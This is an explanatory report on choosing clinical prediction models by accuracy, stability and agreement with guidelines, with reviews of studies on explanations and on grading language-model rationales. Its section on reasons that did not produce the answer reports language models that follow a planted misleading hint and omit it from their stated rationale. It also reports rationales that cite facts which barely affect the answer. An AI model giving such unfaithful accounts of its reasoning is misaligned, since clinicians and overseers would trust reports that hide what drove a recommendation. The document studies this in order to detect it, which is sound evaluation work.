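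IE = [sp + (γ − s)(π − sp)/(1 − s)] / γπ

Here π is the share of patients with the condition, p is the model's precision and γ is the share of patients staff can act on. The letter s is the share they act on because the model flagged them, so it cannot exceed γ. The middle term covers spare capacity, which staff use on randomly chosen unflagged patients. If the model flags more patients than staff can act on, the formula reduces to p/π.

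Suppose trauma teams can see only 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. The sensor model flags 4,250, of whom 450 are seriously injured, so its precision is 10.6% and its efficiency is 10.6/5, or 2.1. The teams would find about 106 serious injuries with the sensor model, 104 with the postcode model and 100 with the checklist model, compared with 50 by picking at random. The limit on capacity shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 30 patients to six, so choosing a model by agreement would miss fewer additional injuries. But the formula assumes the 1,000 are drawn at random from the flagged patients. Real teams would start with the highest predicted risks, so the true gap could be larger.

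#### Stability when the data are noisy

The other proposal from Zhang and colleagues tests each model, without retraining it, on many altered copies of the validation data. The software adds small random errors to measurements and occasionally switches categories, but leaves the outcomes unchanged. The team scores each model on every copy and picks the model with the best low-end score, such as the 25th percentile.

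Zhang and colleagues selected models with this method and with ordinary validation, then compared how well the selected models did on separate test data.

| Data and measure | Noisy copies better | Ordinary validation better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer, 10% capacity | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Cervical cancer, F1 score | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Breast cancer, 10% capacity | 52% | 20% | 28% |
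| Breast cancer, 50–90% capacity | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The researchers chose the amount of noise that gave the largest advantage, so these results are probably too favourable. The best noise level for the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was one millionth on the cervical cancer data. Noise that small should change almost no predictions, so robustness is unlikely to explain the lead. The percentages also appear to come from only about 25 or 30 comparisons per dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single noise level suits every dataset and that clinicians may need to set the level.

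Testing the models with realistic noise would not reveal that one relies on the ambulance station. Blood pressure readings contain errors, but crews nearly always record their own station correctly, so the test could make that model look more robust than one that relies on vital signs.

#### Stability of one patient's estimate

Miller and Blume measured how much a patient's predicted risk changes when developers retrain a model. They trained each kind of model 100 times and tested it on 10,000 patients. In simulated data with 500 training patients, the models' average accuracy ranged only from 72.4% to 73.8%. But for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of predictions covered 26 percentage points with ordinary logistic regression and 49 with the larger neural network. With 5,000 training patients, these ranges narrowed to 8 and 15 points.

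A wide range of estimates matters most when it crosses the threshold for action. Miller and Blume therefore also calculate how often two retrained versions classify the same patient differently. If 90 of 100 versions flag a patient, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 18%. In data from a trial of heart attack treatments, the neural networks' estimates varied more than logistic regression's, but much of this variation was among patients far above the 7% threshold, whose classification rarely changed.

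Miller and Blume argue that this kind of reliability should be a primary criterion when accuracy is comparable. Their simulation somewhat favours logistic regression, because a logistic model generated the data. They also describe the effect of random starting values as comparable to that of new training data, but with 500 patients the larger network's range was 14 points from random starts and 49 from new data. A team that already retrains its candidates to see how much their agreement scores vary can still add the measure with little extra work, although it cannot show whether a model relies on the right things.

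#### Using several models and abstaining

The team may not have to choose a single model. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several and referring a patient to an expert when the models disagree. Suppose the service runs the sensor and postcode models together. Of the 500 seriously injured patients, both models catch 425, both miss 35, and they disagree on 40. If they also disagree on 760 of the other patients, an expert has to review 800 people. An expert who judged them all correctly would reduce the number of missed patients from 50 with the sensor model alone to 35, and avoid 380 of that model's false alarms.

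That could be a good use of a specialist's time in a clinic, but an ambulance crew at the roadside can't wait for it. An expert also wouldn't see the 35 seriously injured patients whom both models miss.

### What to record

A reader should be able to repeat the choice from the record and see what would have changed it. For the invented service, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
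|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 patients, 500 seriously injured, with dates and stations |
| Rule, written before scoring | Reject if over 5% of importance is on forbidden factors; allow at most 25 extra misses per 10,000; then take the highest agreement |
| Guideline reference | 2021 field triage edition, both clinicians' versions, review date |
| Explainer | Method, settings and results of the faithfulness tests |
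| Rejected models | Postcode: 12% on a forbidden factor. Checklist: 30 extra misses (95% interval 15 to 45) |
| Decision | Sensor model; agreement did not affect the choice |
| Known weakness | Depends on one type of carbon dioxide sensor |

The record should also list any other explainers, formulas or rules the team tried.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for published studies of prediction models. Several items cover this decision. Researchers should explain why they chose the type of model and the measures for comparing models, describe how they set thresholds, say where to find the study protocol, and report performance with confidence intervals.

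The checklist's glossary says that the data for evaluating a model should not overlap with the data for selecting it. The service therefore cannot use its 10,000 patients both to choose the sensor model and to report a sensitivity of 90%. The best of several scores tends to be high partly by chance, so the service needs new patients for the final estimate.

TRIPOD+AI has no item on whether a model agrees with clinical guidelines. It covers what researchers should report and does not prescribe how to develop a model, so a team that compares models by agreement should report it along with its other measures.

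### What regulators ask for

#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains which software US law exempts. Exempt software must meet four criteria, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software.

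Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because professionals are unlikely to have time for such a review. One of the FDA's examples is a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. A trauma triage model for ambulance crews would almost certainly count as a device too, no matter how well it agreed with the field triage guideline.

For slower decisions, explanations can affect whether the FDA considers a model a device. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because it does not show doctors which key variables influenced its suggestions. The FDA also recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to guideline criteria.

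The part of the guidance closest to a test of agreement covers a model's inputs. Well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, should support each input's relevance to the patient's care. It would be hard to justify using an ambulance station as an input on that basis. An input that fails this test makes the software a device, but the FDA may still authorize it. The guidance doesn't require anyone to calculate an agreement score.

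These rules may change. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

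#### European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and the reasons for them. The systems must also be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate and robust. The Act does not require agreement with clinical guidelines, though a team could cite an agreement score among the reasons for its choice of model.

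The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, which include emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A triage model could fit both descriptions, so its developers should get legal advice on which date applies.

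### When to choose again

A choice of model depends on the data, the guideline and the conditions at the time. Different changes call for different amounts of work:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New edition of the guideline | The reference, the veto list and the agreement scores |
| Retrained model | Performance, explanations, faithfulness tests and agreement |
| New sensors, laboratory tests or ambulance districts | Performance on recent patients, then the decision rule |
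| New treatment | The outcome data and the directions in the reference |
| More or fewer staff | Thresholds, net benefit and intervention efficiency |
| New candidate model | The whole comparison |

Retraining is the easiest of these to overlook because the model keeps its name, and usually its accuracy, even when its explanations and individual risk estimates change.

The service should also count missed patients continuously, without waiting for a known change, because a model's predictions may get worse while its agreement score stays almost the same.

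## Whether agreement leads to safer models and better care

A model chosen for its agreement with a guideline might stay more accurate when the patients or the hospital change, and clinicians might make better decisions with a model whose explanations they recognize. Researchers have tested both ideas, but usually not in studies of how to choose among finished models.

### Clinicians' views on what a model has learned

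The best evidence that clinical knowledge helps with new patients comes from intensive care. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used 24,508 cases from a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from 17 facts about each patient. The software reduced the data to 126 rules that each pick out a group of patients, such as those with "age over 75, systolic pressure below 80 and coma score below 10".

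Without seeing the death rates, fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death relative to that of all the patients on a five-point scale. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the groups twice, by the clinicians' ratings and by the actual death rates. A larger gap between a group's two ranks meant that the clinicians disagreed more with the data.

Death rates generally rose with the clinicians' ratings, but the clinicians seem to have been wrong about six of the twelve most disputed rules. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 with no other serious problem, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin. Three other rules led the researchers to faults in the data.

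One fault was that the database gave the lowest possible coma score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responses staff can't test. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube. The data therefore made a very low coma score look less dangerous than it is.

The other fault concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, yet patients with a high ratio died more often than the clinicians expected. Each missing ratio had been replaced with the average, 333, so a rule that started at 337 included only patients whose ratio had been recorded. About 60% of patients with a recorded ratio had a breathing tube, compared with 6% of those whose ratio was missing. Among patients above 337, 13% of those with a tube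 died, compared with 4.6% of the rest.

The oxygen ratio was the most important variable for both the clinicians and a random forest trained on the data. A score based on ranked features would have counted this as agreement, although the forest used the ratio to detect who had a breathing tube and the clinicians used it to judge how well the patients' lungs worked. The difference was discovered only because the clinicians rated the risk of specific groups of patients.

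The researchers then removed the most disputed rules and tested the model again. It performed worse on held-out patients from the same data, but better on the same patients after the database's managers had recalculated many of the values, and better on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Performance fell when the researchers removed so many rules that only the 53 least disputed were left. On the newer release of the database, a model limited to less disputed rules reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for a model with all the rules.

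Clinical knowledge helped only once the data had changed, as expected from the argument for a second criterion. A team therefore can't learn from its own held-out patients how much weight to give agreement. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, with enough data, tuning a model on patients who resemble the training patients will reduce the weight on clinicians' views to zero.

All the patients came from one hospital, so the study doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere. The researchers also used the clinicians' views to edit one model, not to choose between several finished ones. Some of the gain may have come from having fewer rules, because a simpler model is less likely to fit chance patterns. Removing the same number of rules at random would show how much.

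*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a similar check for prostate cancer. The researchers forced XGBoost models to follow the opposite of what clinicians had learned from experience. These models did significantly worse than unconstrained ones at every training set size, so the content of a constraint matters. But this doesn't prove that correct constraints help with new patients.

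### Explanations in the right part of an X-ray

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected networks that rely on the right part of an X-ray to do better on new patients. To test this, they built a shortcut into two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from one imaging centre, and in the test data 90% came from another. In the second, the direction of the X-ray beam was linked to pneumonia in the same way. With the shortcut, an ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.70 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.20 for pneumonia, which is far worse than guessing.

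The researchers then tried five ways of training a network to ignore everything outside a marked region. One scrambled the rest of each training image. ActDiff and an adversarial method encouraged the network to process scrambled and intact images similarly, while GradMask and RRR penalized sensitivity to pixels outside the region. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the marked region and the pixels identified as most influential by the gradients method.

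| Training | Heart AUROC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUROC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Across the six rows, the rank correlation between overlap and AUROC is about 0.4 for enlarged hearts and −0.5 for pneumonia. A team that chose by overlap would have picked ActDiff, a fairly good network, for enlarged hearts and GradMask, which was no better than guessing, for pneumonia.

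One likely reason is that a shortcut can lie inside the marked region. If two hospitals' images differ in contrast, they differ in the middle of the chest as well as at the edges. The region was also crude in the heart task, a circle that left out the edges of the image. Unfaithful explanations could be another reason, although GradMask had more overlap than ActDiff for pneumonia under all three explainers in the study. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large artificial shifts, so overlap and performance may be linked in other settings.

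The result probably applies less to models that use tables of patient data. The ambulance station has its own column, so a faithful explanation can separate it from blood pressure. But a column that clinicians consider important can also contain a shortcut, as the oxygen ratio shows.

In both studies, expert knowledge helped after the data changed. ActDiff raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, although it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the shortcut was absent. But the explanations didn't show which networks had benefited. Neither study tested the selection procedure itself. That would require scoring several finished models for agreement at one hospital and checking whether the highest-scoring ones did best at others.

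More recent evidence on language models is no more encouraging. *T-FIX* (2025) compared six models' written explanations with experts' criteria and found no consistent association between agreement and accuracy. Agreement therefore measures something that accuracy does not, as a second criterion for choosing models should, but this finding gives no reason to expect models that agree more with experts to make fewer mistakes.

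### The objection to plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation, so the people who need one can judge only whether it sounds right. Comparing explanations with features that experts have marked as important has the same problem, because the experts mark what the model should use, which may differ from what it does use.

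An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

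In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh extend the objection to reasonably faithful explainers. They are mainly concerned about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading. When they compared 16 explainers on models that grade brain tumours, the explainers with more plausible explanations on average also produced more misleading ones. The explainers also differed in faithfulness, which may account for part of this result.

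They also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a doctor and a model together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor is 80% accurate and a model 90%, and the doctor accepts 70% of the model's correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80%, or 87%. If the explanations instead lead the doctor to accept 90% of the correct predictions and only 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 93%. Both figures assume that the doctor either accepts a prediction or decides alone, and that the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's.

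### Judging the model instead of the explainer

These objections are about choosing or training explainers. Like the objection from Rawal and colleagues, they are much weaker when a team compares models using the same explainer. Wang and Wang (2022) make the same distinction in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. When a faithful explanation doesn't match prior knowledge, they attribute the mismatch to the model, and they consider finding such mismatches the purpose of explanations.

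Jin, Li and Hamarneh concede that when the explainer is fixed and developers optimize the model for plausibility, the model may learn features closer to those people use and make fewer errors. They object that this does not improve the explainer, but a team choosing a model does not need to improve the explainer.

The reply depends on the explainer being faithful, but even a faithful explanation can give a meaningless score. Wang and Wang showed this with a simple linear model that recognizes handwritten digits. In every image, the model's most influential pixel was inside a box drawn around the digit, so it scored 100%. They then changed the weights on one corner pixel so that the model's outputs for all ten digits rose by the same amount. The predictions didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.5%, but the corner pixel became the most influential in every image and the score fell to 0%.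 A removal test would show that the corner pixel has no effect on which digit the model chooses, so a team should run one before rejecting a model for a very low score.

People can also read too much into a faithful explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone, which makes the selected words a faithful explanation. But the first component could classify the text itself and pass on the result by selecting, say, commas for one class and full stops for another. A reader would wrongly assume that the meaning of the words mattered. Clinicians who saw "oxygen ratio" at the top of a list would make a similar mistake if they concluded that the model was assessing the lungs.

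The reply also covers only the choice of model. If clinicians see the chosen model's explanations, those explanations can still mislead them. Suppose two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. The first model's explanations look reasonable for 90% of patients and the second's for 50%, whether or not the prediction is correct. Selecting by agreement favours the first model, so clinicians see 90 wrong predictions with convincing explanations instead of 50. To reduce this risk, the team can calculate agreement separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and prefer a model whose explanations look worse when it is wrong.

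### When the standard misses something real

A study of knee pain in the United States shows what a hospital could lose by preferring models that agree with an accepted standard. Doctors commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, developed decades ago in research on white British patients. Black patients in the study reported much more pain than other patients, but differences in grade accounted for only 9% of that gap. Taken at face value, this suggests that most of the gap comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

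The researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain each patient reported, instead of the grade a doctor would give. In 1,295 other patients, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap in reported pain. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard grade doesn't measure.

The grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. An agreement score based on those features would have penalized the network for the remaining variation, although that may be what made it useful. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the network relied on. The evidence for the network came from tests of its predictions. It predicted pain better than the grade even within racial and income groups, so it had not simply learned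 to recognize who was Black or poor. The researchers also found no sign that it relied on image artefacts or on one recruitment site.

The choice of measure could affect treatment. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, which made them likely candidates for surgery. Replacing the grade with the network's measure raised this to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they didn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and still needs testing on independent groups of patients.

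Using agreement as a tie-break might not have ruled this network out, because it predicted pain better than the grade did and could have won on performance. The danger is greater when developers train and test their models on doctors' grades, because a model that reproduces the grade then does well on both performance and agreement, and neither score can be used to detect what the grade misses. Low agreement is a good reason to investigate a model, but the mistake may be in the standard, as it apparently was for half of the most disputed rules in the intensive care study.

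### Whether clinicians make better decisions

Explanations could still be worthwhile if they helped clinicians notice when a model was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without a model's predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

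Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased model, but the true effect could be zero (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a model that assigned a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation, a heat map, highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, but the clinicians mostly failed to use this clue. Comparing explanations with a guideline is supposed to catch this kind of error, which is a reason to make the comparison before clinicians use the model. Analysts with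 a written reference and hundreds of pooled explanations have a better chance of noticing a pattern than a doctor looking at one heat map, although the study didn't test this.

Other experiments have found that predictions help much more than explanations do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

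In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Clinicians' confidence rose slightly when explanations were added.

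Clinicians' opinions of explanations are an uncertain guide to the explanations' effects. In the ultrasound study, clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The model's advice had no more influence with explanations than without them. A hospital therefore can't assume a model is safer to use because staff like its explanations.

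### Whether agreeable explanations hide errors

Wrong advice can mislead radiologists even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

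A convincing explanation might make this worse. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed the data from the 35 neurosurgeons, who had scored from 0 to 10 how well each explanation matched their own clinical judgement. The average score was 6.5 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it didn't. The association remained after the researchers allowed for how easy each scan was. But a surgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis as the model would probably agree with it and like its explanation, so plausible explanations may not have changed anyone's mind.

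*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, covers 11 studies of whether clinicians' trust matched a system's competence. Three reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. But the review also cites an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

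These experiments used written cases and stored images, and measured decisions, not patients' health. A hospital can at least test how its own staff respond. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable design, in which doctors chose insulin doses for ten cases after seeing a model's recommendation and an explanation that, unknown to them, had been scrambled. For a model chosen by agreement, the hospital should also include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations, because choosing by agreement can make these errors more common.

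## Choosing among language models that explain themselves in words

Hospitals now also choose among large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A clinician describes a patient, and the model replies with a recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale contains no importance scores, so someone has to read it and check whether it uses the guideline points that matter for that patient.

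A language model can answer correctly but give a flawed rationale, and accuracy does not measure this. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024) found that GPT-4 with vision, which could read images as well as text, gave flawed rationales for some of its correct answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found the same problem in four later open models, which it tested on the Spanish exam for specialist training. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, gave a wrong reason for rejecting another option in 38% of its correct answers. The share was 13% to 19% for the other three.

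### The procedure for written rationales

1. **Select cases.** They should cover the guideline's different branches, including unusual and borderline patients. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, turned articles from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, into decision trees and generated cases from individual branches. They removed any mention of the guideline from the cases.
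2. **List the points.** For each case, two clinicians write down what a sound rationale must use and mark any point that decides the answer.
3. **Run each model several times.** Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models each question ten times. The lists of key facts that a model gave in different runs had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.14, though some of the variation may be in wording.
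4. **Grade each point yes or no**, without letting the final answer influence the grade.
5. **Report answers and rationales separately.**

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the grading. A 62-year-old man develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray after a week in hospital for a stroke. The model has to name the likely microbe. The experts listed three points: the signs suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests he caught pneumonia in hospital, and the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B made the first two points but chose a different bacterium, so it scored 2/3 for reasoning and 0 for its answer. A model's overall reasoning score is its average over all cases.

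This score gives every point the same weight, even though the missing point decided the answer. It also leaves out false statements that the experts had no reason to list. A team should therefore report decisive points separately and count dangerous errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues use a four-level scale on which the worst level covers contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses and missed signs of a life-threatening condition.

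Writing the lists takes a lot of clinicians' time. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for every case. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) had 20 clinicians write 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases. It estimates that a language model can write such guides for about a thousandth of the cost, and recommends using the model's guides alongside the clinicians'.

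Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital tests two models on 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound rationale | 62 | 74 |
| Right answer, flawed rationale | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong answer, sound rationale | 3 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, flawed rationale | 15 | 10 |

Model A is right in 82 cases and model B in 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But model A's rationale is sound in only 65 cases, compared with 84 for model B. The second row is the most informative because an ordinary accuracy test would count its 20 cases as successes, even though the rationales are unsound.

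The cases also have to require reasoning. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of them. On four of five questions about managing patients, it earned at least 80% of the points from equally short openings. A team can test models on just the openings of its own cases and drop any points they earn without reading about the patient.

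### When answers and reasoning rank models differently

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve models on 500 difficult questions from public datasets, and ten medical experts graded the rationales. OpenAI's o3 had the highest answer accuracy, at 69%. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model from Google, was right only 38% of the time but had the best reasoning score, with rationales that contained 76% of the points the experts considered necessary.

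Several things could explain this reversal besides better reasoning. A longer rationale has more chances to include each point. The software accepted only exact matches to the correct answer, so it may have marked some of MedGemma's correct answers wrong because of their format. Some models may have seen the public questions in training, which would raise their accuracy without improving their rationales. In any case, a model that is wrong on most questions would not reach the shortlist, even if its rationales were complete.

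In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models know clinical guidelines with how well they apply them. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation between a doctor and a patient for each. In the recognition test, a model read the whole conversation and identified the recommendation in it. In the application test, the conversation stopped just before the doctor's advice, and the model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o graded the results.

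| Model | Recognized | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 21.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.36. GPT-5 and Llama3-8B recognized almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 applied nearly three times as many. DeepSeek-R1's lead in recognition may be partly an artefact, because Tan and colleagues used that model to write the conversations. On the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, every model recognized a larger share than it did overall but applied a smaller share.

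The application scores are probably somewhat harsh, because a reply that sensibly asked the patient another question first would fail if it left out the recommendation.

Bergamaschi and colleagues graded complete management plans instead of single recommendations. Seven of Google's Gemini models worked through 3,200 cases, and an automated grader judged that between 71.6% and 83.1% of their unaided plans followed the guidance. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for a separate set of 200 cases, and 50.5% of these met the same standard. Only 2% of the physicians' plans had a major fault. Most of the other failing plans left something out, often in hospital or specialist cases, and doctors tend to write short notes. A hospital that grades plans against a full list should therefore separate omissions from harmful advice, or it may choose the model that writes the most.

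Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies, so a hospital can reuse the methods but not the rankings.

### When the written reason did not produce the answer

Language models can produce a reasonable rationale for an answer they reached in some other way. One test is to remove a fact that the rationale cites and ask the question again. Bolla and colleagues did this with 150 medical exam questions, and removing a cited fact changed the answer for only 23.3% of the facts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blacking out the part of the question behind one reasoning step at a time changed the answer for about 10% of the steps.

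These figures probably understate how faithful the rationales are. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would still make the same diagnosis without one of them. Easy cases tend to contain several such clues, which could explain why removing a cited fact changed only 21% of correct answers in Bolla and colleagues' study, against 40% of wrong ones.

A model whose answers vary by chance from run to run will seem to depend on whatever the tester removed from the question. The team should ask the model the unaltered question several times and count how often its answer changes.

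Adding a misleading hint gives clearer evidence of whether a model's explanation leaves out something that changed its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to 100 exam questions saying a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A hospital could run the same test by adding a colleague's mistaken diagnosis to the patient's notes.

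*Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for omissions more systematically. It estimates how much each fact in a question affects the model's answer and compares this with how much the explanation implies it does. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected a Claude model's answer more than any other fact, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. A test that removes only the facts cited in an explanation would miss this omission.

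Another approach is to change a clinical detail in the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across eleven models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

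However, two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A rationale doesn't have to mention a detail that makes no difference. Most of the eleven models were also much smaller than those a hospital is likely to consider.

The test is more useful when the changed fact determines what the guideline recommends. Under the field triage guideline, a 70-year-old with a systolic pressure of 105 should go to the highest-level trauma centre, because the threshold for patients aged 65 and over is 110. If the team changes the pressure to 125 and the patient meets no other criterion, the model's rationale and recommendation should both change.

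| | Recommendation changes | Recommendation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale uses the new pressure** | Expected result | The model states the fact but doesn't apply it |
| **Rationale ignores the new pressure** | The rationale leaves out what changed the answer | The model overlooks the fact |

The team should also change something irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation, to check that the recommendation stays the same. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the rationale is complete, but repeated failures are a good reason to distrust it. Few medical evaluations include tests like these. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found faithfulness to be the weakest part of existing methods and identified only one clinical study that tested it by removing evidence.

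### When a model cites the guideline without applying it

A hospital can give the model the guideline text along with the patient's details. This helps considerably, but the model may still misapply the text. The best Gemini model's adherence rose to 96.2% when it was given only the relevant excerpt. In some of the remaining errors, the model gave more weight to a striking symptom than to a numerical threshold in the text, or delayed an action that the guidance called for immediately.

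All seven Gemini models did better with the excerpt than with the full article, which also covers other kinds of patients. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) similarly found that giving a system all nine of its guidelines instead of only the relevant one reduced agreement on treatment plans by 15.7 percentage points.

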